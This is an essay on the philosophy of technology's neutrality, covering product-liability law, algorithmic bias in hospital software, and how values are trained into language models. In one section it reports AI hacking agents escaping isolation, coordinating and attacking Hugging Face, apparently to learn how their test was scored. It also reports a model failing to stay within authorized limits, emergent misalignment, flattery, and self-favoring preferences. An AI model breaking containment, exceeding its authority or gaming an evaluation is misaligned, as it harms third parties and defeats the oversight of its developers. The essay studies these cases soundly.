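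Some of the engineers who designed furnaces for the Nazis may not have needed to think of technology as neutral. Katz (2011), in *The Nazi Engineers*, asks how engineers today can avoid the Nazi engineers' "embrace of an evil ideology." An engineer who believes that a massacre is justified has no reason to tell himself that the furnace is only a tool. Research by Shilton provides better evidence about ordinary engineers. Miller cites it for the claim that developers may resist discussing values because they see it as an obstacle to their technical work. That is a good reason to teach engineers that their designs raise moral questions, but such teaching is also compatible with Pitt's view.

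### If every likely use is evil

Miller also argues that the dispute affects what engineers may build. Someone who thinks artifacts are neutral can still refuse to build a death camp because they expect people to use it for murder. Miller thinks the evil embodied in the camp is a stronger reason. If the camp is neutral, he argues, it must also have good uses, which the engineer has to weigh against the bad ones. Nobody should weigh slavery's cheap goods against its cruelty, and Miller thinks the same is true of death camps.

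Suppose an engineer receives an order for a gas chamber. She agrees with Pitt that artifacts contain no values, but she knows that her client plans to murder people in it and that nobody will ever use it for anything else. She therefore has no good uses to weigh against the murders. Her reason to refuse would probably be no stronger if she also believed that the chamber was evil.

When Pitt calls the chamber neutral, he means only that it contains no values, which could be true even if all its uses were terrible. Miller would ask how a chamber with only terrible uses could be neutral, but that objection treats "neutral" as meaning that the good and bad uses balance.

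The comparison with slavery doesn't help Miller much either. Slavery is something people do to one another, so Pitt can condemn it without saying anything about artifacts. He can also hold that knowingly helping a murderer is wrong whatever the benefits. Miller seems to be arguing mainly against the idea that engineers should decide everything by adding up good and bad consequences, and someone who thinks artifacts are neutral can reject that idea too.

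Embodied evil might still make a difference in two kinds of case. First, suppose a rival firm will build an identical gas chamber if the engineer refuses. Her refusal would save nobody, so preventing deaths gives her no reason to refuse. Evil embodied in the chamber would still give her one, but so would the wrong of being an accomplice. Most people think a man shouldn't drive a getaway car even if the robbers have another driver waiting.

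The other kind of case is an emergency. Miller imagines that most people have turned into flesh-eating zombies and that the survivors are considering gas chambers for them. If artifacts are neutral, he says, building the chambers might be acceptable, but if Katz is right, they are inherently evil and nobody should build them. Many readers will doubt that this difference favors Katz. If the zombies are mindless and about to eat everyone, the chambers have a different purpose from the Nazi ones, and it isn't obvious that they embody the same evil. Miller points out that the Nazis also described their victims as less than human. That is an excellent reason to distrust anyone who proposes building gas chambers, but it concerns what people are likely to do with them.

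So Miller's argument works best against an engineer who is unsure. A client can always invent a good use, and an engineer who thinks only about possible uses may believe him. She would do better to look at the design and ask why a shower room needs false spigots.

### How the law separates design from use

American courts can usually decide who pays for a harm without deciding whether artifacts have values. Under a widely used rule, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a product is defective in design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe. Like the comparison between coal gas and natural gas, this test involves comparing two designs without judging the character of the person using them.

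In 2005, Congress gave gun makers special protection from some lawsuits. According to *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit* (2025), a note from the law firm Wiley, Congress was reacting to a series of suits that tried to make gun companies pay for harm caused by other people, mostly criminals, who misused guns. In the findings in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), Congress describes suits over firearms that "operate as designed and intended." The act bars such suits from every federal and state court, and the U.S. Code shows that judges also had to dismiss any already under way.

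Congress meant "as designed" as a defense, because a gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger isn't broken. Katz bases an accusation on nearly the same fact, that the gas chambers worked as their builders intended.

The act has exceptions, including one for injuries that result from a defective design. But if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, the act treats the shooting as the sole legal cause of the injury. This is close to the slogan that people kill, and it is stricter than Pitt's brakes example. Pitt could blame a reckless manufacturer along with the shooter, but under this rule a court can blame only the shooter.

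Mexico tried to use a different exception, which covers companies that cause harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. It sued Smith & Wesson and other companies in Massachusetts. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico claimed that the companies designed, marketed and sold guns in ways they knew would arm Mexican drug cartels. The Congressional Research Service reports that the trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it, holding that Mexico had adequately alleged that the companies aided and abetted illegal sales.

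In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in its suit against gun manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with. Knowing that some dealers sold to traffickers, and failing to stop them, wasn't enough to make the manufacturers liable. Mexico also objected to the design of some guns, including military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names that it said appealed to cartels. Kagan answered that these guns were legal and that many ordinary people bought them.

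Her answer resembles the last condition of Miller's test, which concerns whether a feature has any other reasonable justification. A pistol that cartel members like may also appeal to a collector in Texas. But the Court was deciding whether the companies had helped criminals in the sense the law requires, not whether guns are neutral. It did not decide whether the companies' conduct was a close enough cause of Mexico's losses.

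Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act mostly protects online companies from liability for what their users post, so people who sue them often challenge the design of the product instead. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash argued that a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video encouraged dangerous driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't block the claim, because Snap had designed the filter itself. The court didn't decide whether the filter was to blame for the crash.

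In 2023 a federal judge in California applied the same distinction, feature by feature, to a large group of suits against social media companies. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and over accounts that were hard to delete, but not over endless feeds, because she considered those part of publishing. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said that their platforms had addicted her as a child. The verdict doesn't settle the other suits, but this jury didn't accept that she alone was responsible for her use of the platforms.

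Chatbots make it harder to separate design from content, because the company's own system produces the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of chatbots that her 14-year-old son had talked to before he died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her claims go forward insofar as they concerned defects in the app's design, but not the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury had to separate the two.

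OpenAI has used the distinction between design and use to defend itself. In November 2025, responding to a suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, it argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm. This defense is weaker if the chatbot's design encouraged what the company calls misuse.

### When neither user nor designer chose the harm

In all these cases, someone at least chose to use the product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was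 scored.

OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, moved to contain them and published a technical report on the incident. It later paused some of its training for two weeks. Acknowledging that the agents were its own made the company, rather than the agents, responsible for dealing with them, though it didn't amount to accepting legal liability.

Pitt's way of tracing fault still works fairly well here. People at OpenAI decided to test the agents' hacking skills, set the task, and built the barriers meant to contain them. They hadn't chosen Hugging Face as a target, but a manufacturer is responsible for faulty brakes even though it doesn't choose which pedestrian the car hits. An agent that is good at breaking into computers might well break out of a test, so this kind of harm was foreseeable even if the details weren't.

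The comparison with brakes has another weakness. Brakes that fail have stopped doing their job, and an inspector can check for that. The agents were breaking into computers, as the test was meant to measure, but they attacked a target outside the test. An inspector who checked only their hacking ability would have found nothing wrong. He would also have needed to check whether they would attack someone else's system if that might help them with the test.

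Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone has taken all reasonable care. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap." He argued that if a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to blame them. Pitt's method assumes that somebody fell short, which may not be true in such a case.

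The law offers a partial answer. Someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if they built a good cage, because they chose to keep it. A court could treat the developers of dangerous agents the same way. That would settle who pays, but it would give up Pitt's claim that someone is always at fault. The Hugging Face attack doesn't disprove that claim, since better barriers might have prevented the attack. After July 2026, a company that runs a similar test with similar barriers will find it much harder to say that it couldn't have known the risk.

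## How values are built into AI systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face resulted from a long series of choices by people at OpenAI, who picked the training data, the goals and the test. Anyone who builds an AI system makes choices like these, mostly before anyone uses it. Ethicists were slow to examine these choices. Brey (1998) observed that writers on computer ethics tended to take the design of computer systems for granted, and asked only how people should use them or how governments should regulate that use.

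### Three sources of bias

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed calling a computer system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. By this definition, a program that crashes at random isn't biased, because its errors follow no pattern. A program that always turns down loan applicants with no income does so systematically, but most people wouldn't call it unfair, so it wouldn't count as biased either.

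Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by its origin, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from the limits of the technology, and emergent bias from the circumstances of use. A city might build a program that matches tenants with apartments. If landlords have long refused to rent to immigrants and the programmer copies their rules, the bias is preexisting. If the program lists applicants alphabetically and only ten names fit on the screen, it favors people whose names come early in the alphabet, and the bias is technical. If the city designed the program for its own clerks but later opens it to the public, it may shut out people who can't read English. This bias is emergent, since it appears without anyone changing the program, much as Pitt imagined that lower buses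 could change the effect of an unaltered overpass.

In 1996 a computer usually followed a biased rule only if a programmer had written it. Machine learning software derives its rules from many examples, so it can pick up a bias that nobody wrote down. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, trace such biases to the data and to how people select and label it. For instance, some language software learned to associate certain jobs with gender stereotypes.

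### The hospital software that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. They had access to the software's inputs and to what it was trained to predict, which companies usually keep secret. They compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

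The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

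The software didn't use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's health care costs for the following year, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent by score, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a doctor, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Whatever the reasons, software that predicted costs accurately was bound to make Black patients look healthier than they were.

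Predicting costs was an understandable choice, because insurers already have the figures, the program exists partly to save money, and the rest of the industry did the same. To measure the effect of this choice, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The model that predicted illnesses was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs instead of 16.5 percent.

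Winner needed this kind of comparison, in which the hospital, the patients and the stated purpose stayed the same and only the design differed. It also gives Pitt a principled reason to single out one feature of a design, because the choice of what the software should predict made a large difference to whose illness counted. Pitt could still say that the injustice lay in how people had treated Black patients, and that the software contained only a prediction about money.

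According to Becker's Hospital Review, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. But a response quoted by Healthcare Finance News called the researchers' conclusions misleading, on the grounds that hospitals should combine the score with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. This hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking the sickest among them 26.9 percent. So the doctors corrected a little of the bias, but much less than a different design would have.

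More data wouldn't necessarily have helped either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to examine which facts about patients the software should use. If developers train a model to predict a flawed substitute for what they care about, an extra fact can make the model worse. For example, people who live next door to a hospital may run up higher bills without being sicker, so adding addresses could make the model better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need.

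On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the software fails to embody fairness but doesn't embody racism, because there is no sign that anyone designed it to disadvantage Black patients. Klenk can call it unjust more directly, since it made Black patients less likely to get help than equally sick white patients.

### Five kinds of component

The hospital's choice of patients depended on the doctors and the cutoffs as well as the software. In 2020 van de Poel extended his account to whole AI systems, which he thinks can have five kinds of component. The table illustrates them with an imaginary hospital where an AI agent books follow-up visits and is supposed to give the sickest patients the earliest appointments.

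| Component | Example | Can it embody a value? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artifact | A blood-pressure monitor with cuffs for every size of arm | Yes, if people designed it for that value and proper use serves it |
| Institution | A rule that nurses must phone any patient the agent can't reach | Yes, if people made the rule for that value and following it serves the value |
| Human agent | A nurse | No. She has values and can put them into other things. |
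| Artificial agent | The booking agent | Yes, but it can lose the value as it adapts |
| Technical norm | Code that stops the agent from canceling a visit without a nurse's approval | Yes, on the same terms as a rule for people |

Van de Poel uses "institution" to mean a rule that people follow, not an organization. For example, Dutch drivers have to keep to the right, and the police can fine them if they don't. This rule embodies safety because people made it for safety and following it keeps them safe. Technical norms regulate artificial agents in a similar way, through code. People can ignore a rule, but engineers can in principle write a technical norm that an agent never breaks.

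On this account, the whole system embodies a value if it serves that value when everyone follows the rules, and does so because someone designed some of its components for that purpose. The other components needn't embody the value, and the nurse needn't personally care about it. This account suits hospitals, because hardly anyone designs one from scratch. It also means people can sometimes add a value to an existing system by changing a single rule.

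Companies change such rules without changing the model. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* describes Anthropic's revised policy for customers who use its Claude models. From November 12, 2026, customers who use Claude for decisions about people's health, finances or legal rights must have a qualified person oversee those decisions and must tell the people affected. The revision also drops a blanket ban on personalized targeting of voters but still forbids deceptive targeting.

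The booking agent can lose the value built into it by learning, which its designers built it to do, whereas a dike stops protecting people only if it wears out or breaks. Suppose the agent learns that some patients often miss their visits and starts offering them fewer early appointments. If many of those patients are very ill and have no car, the agent may stop serving the sickest within a year, though nobody has rewritten it. Van de Poel says that such an agent has "disembodied" the value.

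His remedy is for people to keep monitoring the system's actual effects and redesign it when necessary. He also suggests preventing the system from changing some technical norms. That would work for the rule about canceling visits, which is easy to write in code. Fairness to the sickest is harder, because the engineers would first have to find a measure of sickness that doesn't repeat the mistake of the cost-predicting software.

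### Following honesty through a language model

Developers train a language model in several stages, and at any stage they can strengthen or lose a value they want the model to have, such as honesty even when the truth will disappoint the user.

Developers first gather a huge amount of text and train the model to predict how it continues. This objective rewards matching what people wrote, whether or not it was true, so a model trained on many confident falsehoods gets better at producing them. Developers can leave out the worst websites, but someone has to decide which ones those are.

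Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers of the kind people prefer. People may prefer an answer because it is accurate or because it flatters them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Like the developers of the hospital software, OpenAI had relied on something that was easy to count but a poor substitute for what the company wanted.

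Developers can also write their values down. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in its current form in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its general-access models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution to create training examples and rank the model's responses. A few rules are absolute, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons, but most of the document sets out principles. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes it as an attempt to instill Anthropic's values in Claude by explaining the reasons for them.

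The last stage is choosing the default settings, which matter most for people who never change them. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, separates rules that no customer can override from defaults that customers may change. For example, a model might present both sides of a political question by default, but a company that sells debating practice could have it argue only one.

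These documents don't fit neatly into van de Poel's table. He thinks artificial agents can't directly follow rules written for people, so someone has to translate the rules into code. But Anthropic wrote its constitution in ordinary English, with Claude as the main audience. Van de Poel could still call it a technical norm, since it works by changing the model during training, but it lacks the main advantage of such norms because nobody can guarantee that the model will follow it. He also thinks artificial agents can't put values into anything because they have no intentions. Anthropic reports that several Claude models contributed to the constitution, so he would have to say that all the values in it came from the human contributors, or at least from the people who approved the text.

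### How closely models follow their written rules

The documents state the values their publishers intend AI systems to have, and the publishers know that the systems may fall short. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may not always match the constitution's ideals, and says only that explaining its reasons makes good values more likely.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where such rules fail. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a user's freedom to choose and the duty to protect the user from harm. When they gave these requests to twelve leading models, the responses diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models also broke the company's published rules much more often in these cases than in others.

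Some of this came from the rules rather than the training. When two principles conflict, a model can't follow both, and if the document doesn't rank them, two models trained on it may reasonably do different things. The researchers also used AI models to judge whether an answer broke the rules, and these judges often disagreed with one another. So the study shows more reliably that written rules leave a lot undecided than exactly how often models break them.

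### Pitt's question, put to a language model

Suppose Pitt asked an engineer at Anthropic to point to the honesty in Claude's blueprint. The engineer could show him the weights, but they are a long list of numbers, none of them labeled "honesty." Pitt would have an even better case than he had with the overpass, because an engineer chose the overpass's clearance, while the training process set all of Claude's weights.

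However, people can sometimes get an AI model to reproduce a document about its intended values, while nobody could recover a written explanation of Moses's low bridges from the bridges themselves. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own core values. The text wasn't in the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model at the start of a conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training.

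Weiss's discovery shows that the weights contained a description of the values, but not that the model held them, since a model could recite the document and then lie. Gabriel and Ghazavi suggest a better approach, which is to treat the question of whether an AI system is compassionate as a question about what it would do across a wide variety of circumstances. People can't learn this from a blueprint, but they can't judge a car's brakes from one with much confidence either, so they test the brakes by driving.

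### When a narrow change has broad effects

Testing conduct is harder when a small change in training can affect behavior that seems unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security hole, without any warning. They then asked the model about other subjects. On a small set of selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a wider range of questions.

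The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but in these examples the users said they needed it for a computer security class. That model showed almost none of the broader effect. Since the code was the same, the effect depended on whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving someone or helping a student.

The two planners built identical low overpasses for different reasons, and their motives left no trace in the concrete. In the experiment, however, training on the same lines of code produced different models depending on the purpose the examples implied. A purpose can therefore make a physical difference to a finished language model, at least if it shows up in the training text.

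OpenAI researchers went further in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found patterns of activity inside the model that accompanied the bad answers, and could make those answers more or less frequent by strengthening or weakening the patterns. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to largely undo the damage. The work on the patterns comes fairly close to what Pitt asked for, since the researchers could point to something in the artifact and show what it did. Pitt might answer that they had found a cause of certain sentences, and that only people can say the sentences are bad.

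On van de Poel's account, the damaged model doesn't embody contempt for human beings, because nobody designed it to. Betley and colleagues trained it to write insecure code, not to recommend slavery. The model has only stopped embodying the good conduct that OpenAI intended. That kind of conclusion was plausible for a bus with high steps, but it seems too mild for a model that keeps producing arguments for enslaving people.

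The gap between intention and result also matters before a product is released. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. OpenAI clearly intended it to stay within them. In van de Poel's terms, the tests gave the company evidence that the model didn't embody this value. Such tests can only sample the situations a model will meet, so passing them would have been weaker evidence than failing them.

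### Can a model be neutral?

The US government has tried to regulate the values in the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He complained, among other things, of an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. The order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking," which includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools." Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

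In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and ask sellers for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles.

Pitt could support all of this without giving up his view, because the order restricts what developers do. But its ban covers only *intentional* judgments, and most of the biases in this section were accidental. A slant that a model picks up from its training text, or from the tastes of the people who rated its answers, may be just as strong as a deliberate one. To remove an accidental slant, a developer has to change the model's answers on purpose, which requires some idea of what an unslanted answer would be.

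Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that any technology used on a large scale changes the likelihood of different outcomes, and so isn't neutral in that sense. The order doesn't need that kind of neutrality. A judge can be impartial if she treats similar cases alike, even though her rulings change people's lives.

Developers can test for something like this impartiality. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair written from opposite political sides, and measured whether a model helped both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 percent. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main judge, so the difference between the scores is less informative than the method.

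The method works only if the two requests in a pair are comparable. Requests to defend higher taxes and lower taxes clearly are. But a model that made equally good cases for and against the claim that astronauts landed on the moon would violate the order's other principle, which requires models to seek the truth. So somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and political opponents often disagree about that. Refusing to say whether the moon landings happened is also a decision, because it treats the question as open. The order makes such a decision when it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that models must not favor, since supporters of those policies regard them as ordinary fairness.

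Some questions have no neutral answer. If an official asks a model to rank patients for extra care, it has to rank them by something, and ranking them by cost helps different people than ranking them by illness. The model can, however, explain the choice and show who would gain from each ranking. The order allows this, because it permits judgments that users can readily see. A developer can therefore comply by publishing the judgments built into a model, and doesn't have to build a model with none, which would be impossible. The hospital software would have failed even this modest standard, since few of the patients it ranked could have known that it was predicting their bills.

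## Whether an AI system can have values of its own

An AI agent can rank its options and act on the ranking itself, whereas the hospital software ranked patients and left people to decide what to do with the ranking. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that this makes AI agents an exception to the neutrality thesis by Pitt's own standard. Pitt defines a value as a motivating endorsement of a preferred state of affairs. On their reading, a value ranks states of affairs by how desirable they are and motivates whoever holds it to bring about the better ones. Moses may have preferred a beach without Black visitors, but his overpasses could not rank states of affairs or be motivated to bring any about.

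AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, seems different because it has the goal of winning and picks the moves that bring it closer to winning. Swoboda and Lauwaert think that if a goal counts as a preferred state of affairs, an agent that pursues a morally better state of affairs has a moral value.

This argument may also imply that thermostats have values. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heat when the room gets colder than that, so it too picks out one state of affairs and acts to bring it about. Few people would say that it endorses warmth. Either thermostats have values under Pitt's definition, or endorsing a state of affairs takes more than picking it out and acting to bring it about.

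Swoboda and Lauwaert add that if the neutrality thesis were true, trying to give AI systems moral values would be pointless. That doesn't follow, because Pitt can accept that engineers can make an agent behave honestly, just as they can make a car's brakes more reliable. He would only deny that the agent then contains honesty.

### The cash machine and the text games

Swoboda and Lauwaert accept that behaving in line with a value isn't enough to have it, and they explain why using the philosopher James Moor's distinction between kinds of ethical agent. A cash machine shows customers their true balance and pays out what they ask for. Moor calls it an implicit ethical agent, because its designers made it behave honestly but nothing inside it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent has an internal representation of moral concepts and uses it to choose between options. A full ethical agent,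 such as an adult human, also has consciousness and intentions. Swoboda and Lauwaert claim only that AI systems can be explicit ethical agents, which "do ethics" roughly as a program plays chess.

This test excludes the thermostat, which represents nothing moral. But it is hard to reconcile with another test that Swoboda and Lauwaert use elsewhere, by which a technology is value-laden if its design gives people good reason to expect results in line with some value. The cash machine easily passes that test. They could answer that the cash machine is value-laden in a weak sense, as a dike is, and that explicit agents have values in a stronger sense. They would then need evidence that representing morality can change what an agent does.

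Their evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 134 text games in which the player reads about a situation and picks one of several actions. In one game, a masked hunter aims a rifle at the player, who can shoot him, grab the rifle or kick his legs away. Killing him is an achievement that earns points. Pan and colleagues labeled the games' actions for wrongdoing such as killing, stealing and manipulation.

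One of their agents learned by trial and error to choose the actions it expected to earn the most points. They then gave a similar agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's everyday moral judgments. The model rated how immoral each possible action was, and a high rating made the agent less likely to choose it. Suppose the agent expects 10 points for stealing a book and 7 for returning it to the shelf. If the conscience takes 5 points off for stealing, the agent returns the book.

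The agent with the conscience behaved better in ten categories and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the training examples didn't clearly mark white lies and lies of omission as wrong, and that betrayal may sometimes have been the better choice, but they didn't have the data to check. Pan and colleagues also tested agents that ran on the language model GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 to behave morally improved its conduct in every category except deception, where it did slightly worse. It behaved best overall when they also told it not to care about achievements.

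These are early results from agents much weaker than current ones, but they show that a moral model can change an agent's choices. Whether the resulting value belongs to the agent is less clear. The first agent still learned to seek points, and the conscience only adjusted its scores. GPT-4's moral outlook came partly from a paragraph of instructions, which the next user could leave out. Pitt could say the values belonged to the people who judged the training examples and the people who wrote the instructions.

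### What endorsing something requires

Pitt could also say that no score amounts to an endorsement. He would then have to explain what more an endorsement requires, and at least three answers are possible.

One requirement for having values is understanding them. A woman who signs a petition in a language she can't read hasn't endorsed what it says. Similarly, an artificial conscience may have learned only that certain words usually go with certain labels. But current language models can explain why stealing a book is wrong and recognize theft in an unfamiliar case. Understanding comes in degrees, and people can test for it.

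Commitment is another part of having a value. If a man says he values honesty but lies whenever someone words the question differently, we doubt that he values it. Someone committed to a value sticks to it when the wording changes and when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. People can test AI systems for this too.

Consciousness is the hardest to test for. A woman who wants the river in her town to be clean still wants this while she is asleep, so endorsing a goal doesn't require being conscious at the time. Pitt also allows that groups can have values, and a town council has no consciousness apart from its members'. But both examples involve people who are conscious at least some of the time. Pitt's definition doesn't mention consciousness, perhaps because he was thinking only of people and could take it for granted.

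Van de Poel refuses to treat AI systems as agents of the human kind. He thinks they lack consciousness, free will and intentions, and won't have them in the foreseeable future. In his view, physical causes alone can explain what an artificial agent does, but an explanation of what a person does must mention her intentions. He also argues on moral grounds that people who want AI systems to respect human autonomy need to be able to distinguish it from whatever autonomy the systems have. This moral argument is weaker, because we can keep the distinction without denying that AI systems have values. Admitting that dogs have preferences, for example, doesn't make it harder to respect human autonomy.

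The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are not moral agents because they have no mental states. Even if some of their internal states counted as mental, she thought, they still wouldn't have intentions to act that came from their own freedom. But she didn't consider computers neutral. Unlike rocks, they have a purpose, which their designers and users give them, so she counted them as part of the moral world. This describes the cash machine well. It is more doubtful that having values requires the freedom she described, because many philosophers think that earlier causes determine everything people do and still believe that people have values.

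The usual reply is that only a system's function matters. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe two versions of this reply. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders count a system as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can learn new rules for changing that state. Daniel Dennett recommends treating a system as a rational agent with goals when that is the best way to make sense of its behavior, and he thinks such a system really has goals. Gabriel and Ghazavi find it useful to treat AI systems this way but leave open whether the systems really have goals.

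Pitt's pragmatism favors this reply, since a pragmatist has to say what practical difference it makes whether an agent endorses honesty or only functions as if it did. It might affect whether we owe the agent anything, or whether it makes sense to resent the agent. But someone who relies on the agent for medical advice mostly needs to know whether it will keep telling the truth. This doesn't show that AI systems have values. They would need fairly stable preferences that affect what they do, and they may not have them.

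### How coherent are a model's preferences?

The best-known evidence for stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because some models favor one letter.

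They then looked for a score for each outcome, called a utility, that would explain the choices. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. For example, if x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. If no set of scores fits the choices well, the model's preferences are incoherent.

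The scores fitted the preferences of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in about a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time.

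Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had produced the result about nationalities. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favored some countries. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", GPT-4o picked it for every pair.

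Other models also choose a neutral option when one is available. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that each said the options were equal, or that it depended, in 48.2 to 100 percent of its stated answers.

A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model is indifferent, though. If an employer asks a man whether he cares more about Japanese lives than American ones, he will probably say no, whatever he feels. Developers train models to give acceptable answers too. And if GPT-4o were completely indifferent, its forced choices should have balanced out when the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. They didn't, so something made it lean toward some countries. But it may have leaned so slightly that calling this a "value" is misleading, just as a man who always takes the left-hand seat on the bus may not care where he sits.

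Khan and colleagues also found that small format changes affected answers to ordinary opinion questions. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in fifteen countries had answered, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that their rankings stayed much the same when they translated or reworded the questions, relabeled the options, or put a long piece of computer code before the questions. The two findings are compatible, since averaging thousands of choices can produce a steady ranking even if single answers are unreliable.

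Researchers also disagree about why models favor one letter. Mazeika and colleagues think a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference in the only way it can, and they point out that their scores fit better when they average over both orders. *GYROval* (2026) treats the habit as a bias toward particular labels that varies from model to model and persists even when the model is told that the order is random. Averaging would make sense under either explanation, so the better fit doesn't show which is right.

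### A harder test of coherence

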